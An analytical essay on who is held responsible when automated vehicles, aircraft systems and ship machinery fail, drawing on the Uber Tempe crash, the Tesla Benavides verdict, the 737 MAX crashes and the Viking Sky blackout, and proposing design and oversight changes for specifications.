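On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

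Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes might have helped, but they were off while Uber's system was driving, according to METRO Magazine.

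Vasquez was looking towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. According to the NTSB, she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car was about 17 metres from Herzberg when Vasquez looked up, and would have needed 22 metres to stop even if she had braked instantly at 7 metres per second squared. She no longer had control at that point, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

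The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its safety drivers but rarely did. It had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice that Vasquez wasn't watching.

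Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. An Arizona prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

In this case, responsibility only partly matched the ability to prevent the death. Vasquez, the only person convicted, could have prevented it by doing her job, so it's hard to call her a mere scapegoat. But she had a few seconds to act, while Uber had months to keep the Volvo's automatic braking switched on, put a second person in the car or check the recordings. Its managers had every reason to know that people get worse at watching a machine that rarely fails.

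### The crash behind the Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

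Most of the technical facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial. On that road, Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake.

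McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) if he had been watching. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 55 metres to stop, so he had

(305 − 55) / 27.7 ≈ 9.0 seconds

before he had to brake. This was ample for someone watching the road. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The car was then 46 metres away, so it was already too late to stop.

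Both sides agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla had earlier opportunities to prevent it. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of a drive because he had been inattentive. He often got round this by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but didn't retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers switch the function on elsewhere. General Motors already restricted its competing system to suitable roads.

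McGee met only half of the tracing condition. He knew that he was responsible for driving safely and that the car wouldn't stop at signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was the sole cause. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. This weakens the case against Tesla, because nobody can rerun the drive to find out. But the judge, Beth Bloom, pointed out that an injury can have several legal causes, and that there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. According to Fortune (2025), she dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial.

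In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled separately. Responsibility matches the ability to prevent the crash better than in Tempe, since the driver and the company each had a chance to prevent it and each was held responsible. But the jurors chose the percentages by judgement, without a formula linking them to the nine seconds or the 23 strikeouts.

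The verdict was still under appeal in autumn 2026. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla still blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company can't deserve such a punishment when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M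 Crash Verdict*).

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The pilots had far more training than McGee and were trying hard to regain control. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a new system called MCAS responded by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

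The pilots had formal authority throughout, because they could use two switches to cut power to the motor that MCAS was using. But the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, and their displays also showed unreliable speed and altitude. The alert meant to warn them that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards.

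Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely. Of the three crews that faced the fault, they were the only one with an extra pilot and the only one to survive. Their success is therefore poor evidence that the accident crew should have managed it too, or that pilots could be relied on as the safeguard.

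The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again, about six minutes after take-off. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's own performance, including leaving the engines at take-off thrust. So the pilots' actions probably mattered, but Boeing had designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the fault within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012.

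*Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* (Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a failure to follow guidelines during design and certification. American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator. The company agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. The only individual tried, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted.

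Boeing was best able to prevent both 737 MAX crashes and paid for them, so responsibility and ability roughly match at the company level. It's much harder to find a person who was held responsible for the design. After the first crash, Boeing stressed that an existing procedure would have dealt with the fault, which drew attention to the pilots.

### The blackout on *Viking Sky*

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. The crew restarted both propulsion motors after about 40 minutes, and nobody died.

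The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the working diesel generators had too little lubricating oil. Their tanks were between 28 and 40 percent full, while the engine manufacturer recommended around 70 percent. As the ship rolled and pitched, the pumps could no longer draw oil reliably, and the engines' protective systems shut them down. One of the four generators was also out of service, and the investigators concluded that the ship shouldn't have left its previous port in that condition.

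Unlike McGee or the pilots, the crew had hours to act. There were 18 alarms about low oil that morning, the first nearly nine hours before the blackout at 13:58, but the crew didn't understand what they meant. Each alarm cleared within seconds, so an engineer could easily have taken them for an effect of the waves. After the blackout, the engineers also had to restore power in a way they hadn't practised.

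The engineers could have prevented the blackout by adding oil. The company could have kept the ship in port or given the crew clearer limits, and the designers could have made tanks that worked better in rough seas. The Norwegian authority doesn't assign blame or liability, so its report doesn't cover whether the right people were held accountable for the accident. Not having to assign blame probably made it easier for investigators to trace the causes from the engine room to the company and the designers.

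### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and that holding them responsible for its actions is then unfair. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or no official who has to answer to the public. Before the accident, there may be nobody who sees preventing it as their job.

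Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes what happens when people fill a gap in responsibility by blaming whoever is nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its maker, even if the operator had little control. The Lion Air pilots fit this description well. Vasquez and McGee fit it less well because each could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and the idea shouldn't excuse every distracted driver. But it still explains why it is wrong to investigate only the driver.

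Being liable for an accident doesn't mean having had control of the vehicle, so there can still be a gap even if, as lawyers may argue, the law can always name a liable party. Legislators can make the owner, manufacturer or operator pay without proof of fault. Under British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle normally has to compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from others. Victims don't have to wait for experts to argue about software, but the insurer who compensates them had no control over the vehicle.

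The objection has some force, because liability can change behaviour before the next accident. A manufacturer that expects to pay for misuse it has recorded and ignored has a reason to act on the recordings. This works when the liable party can prevent the harm, but the threat of prison won't help a safety driver detect a fault that she has no means of detecting.

### Two claims about 80 percent

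People often say that human error causes 80 percent of shipping accidents, usually when arguing for automation. Krzysztof Wróbel, who had earlier studied how autonomous ships would have fared in past accidents, searched for the origin of the figure. Johnsen and Park report that he concluded in 2021 that it has no scientific basis.

Even a sound figure wouldn't show that automation would prevent 80 percent of accidents. The proportion attributed to human error depends on how far back investigators trace the causes. On *Viking Sky*, they could stop at the engineers who didn't add oil and record a human error, or continue to the tanks and record a design fault. Accident statistics also leave out the accidents that crews prevented, which an unmanned ship would have to avoid without a crew.

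In a discussion with the design researcher Don Norman, Johnsen assumed as a starting point that poor design causes 80 percent of all accidents. The research he and Park cite puts the share at 40 to 50 percent, and they admit that it's hard to estimate because investigations vary so much in quality. His assumption is a useful reminder to examine the design in every case, but as a statistic it has no better support than the 80 percent figure it replaces.

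The two figures can both be true, because an accident can involve both a mistake and a bad design. If each were present in 80 percent of accidents, at least 60 percent would involve both. For a specification, it is more useful to ask which change would have prevented the accident most reliably.

### Returning the findings to the specification

Johnsen and Park want investigators to use the hierarchy of controls here too, which puts design changes before training and procedures. Companies have made some of the changes below, and the evidence suggests others.

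| Finding | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed that the safety driver wasn't watching (Tempe) | Keep the car's original emergency brakes on; alert a supervisor to repeated lapses | Stage a lapse and time how long the supervisor takes to respond |
| A driver could restart Autopilot straight after a strikeout (Benavides) | Make lockouts last; restrict the system to suitable roads | Replay the driver's log under the new rules |
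| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly (737 MAX) | Compare both sensors; limit MCAS to one push; train pilots in a simulator | Give a false sensor reading to crews who don't expect it |
| Low-oil alarms cleared before anyone understood them (*Viking Sky*) | Keep recurring alarms on display; set a minimum oil level for sailing | Ask engineers to explain the alarms and restore power within a set time |

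The replay is worth doing because even a sensible rule might not have prevented the accident that prompted it. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Benavides case suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements. McGee would have triggered this lockout several times in three months, but he could have been between lockouts on the day of the crash. Cummings thought the stricter rules in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended him by then. Replaying his log could test both rules, although he might have behaved differently after the first long lockout.

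Someone must also be required to act on an investigation's findings. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers more effectively. According to the court order, Tesla didn't respond to the report, and McGee's later crash involved both of the problems these recommendations addressed. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB told the American road safety regulator that safety risk management requirements were needed for companies testing automated vehicles on public roads. A specification can't bind the regulator, but it can require the manufacturer to respond to each relevant recommendation by a fixed date, name the person who will make the change, and repeat the failed test before the vehicle goes back into service.
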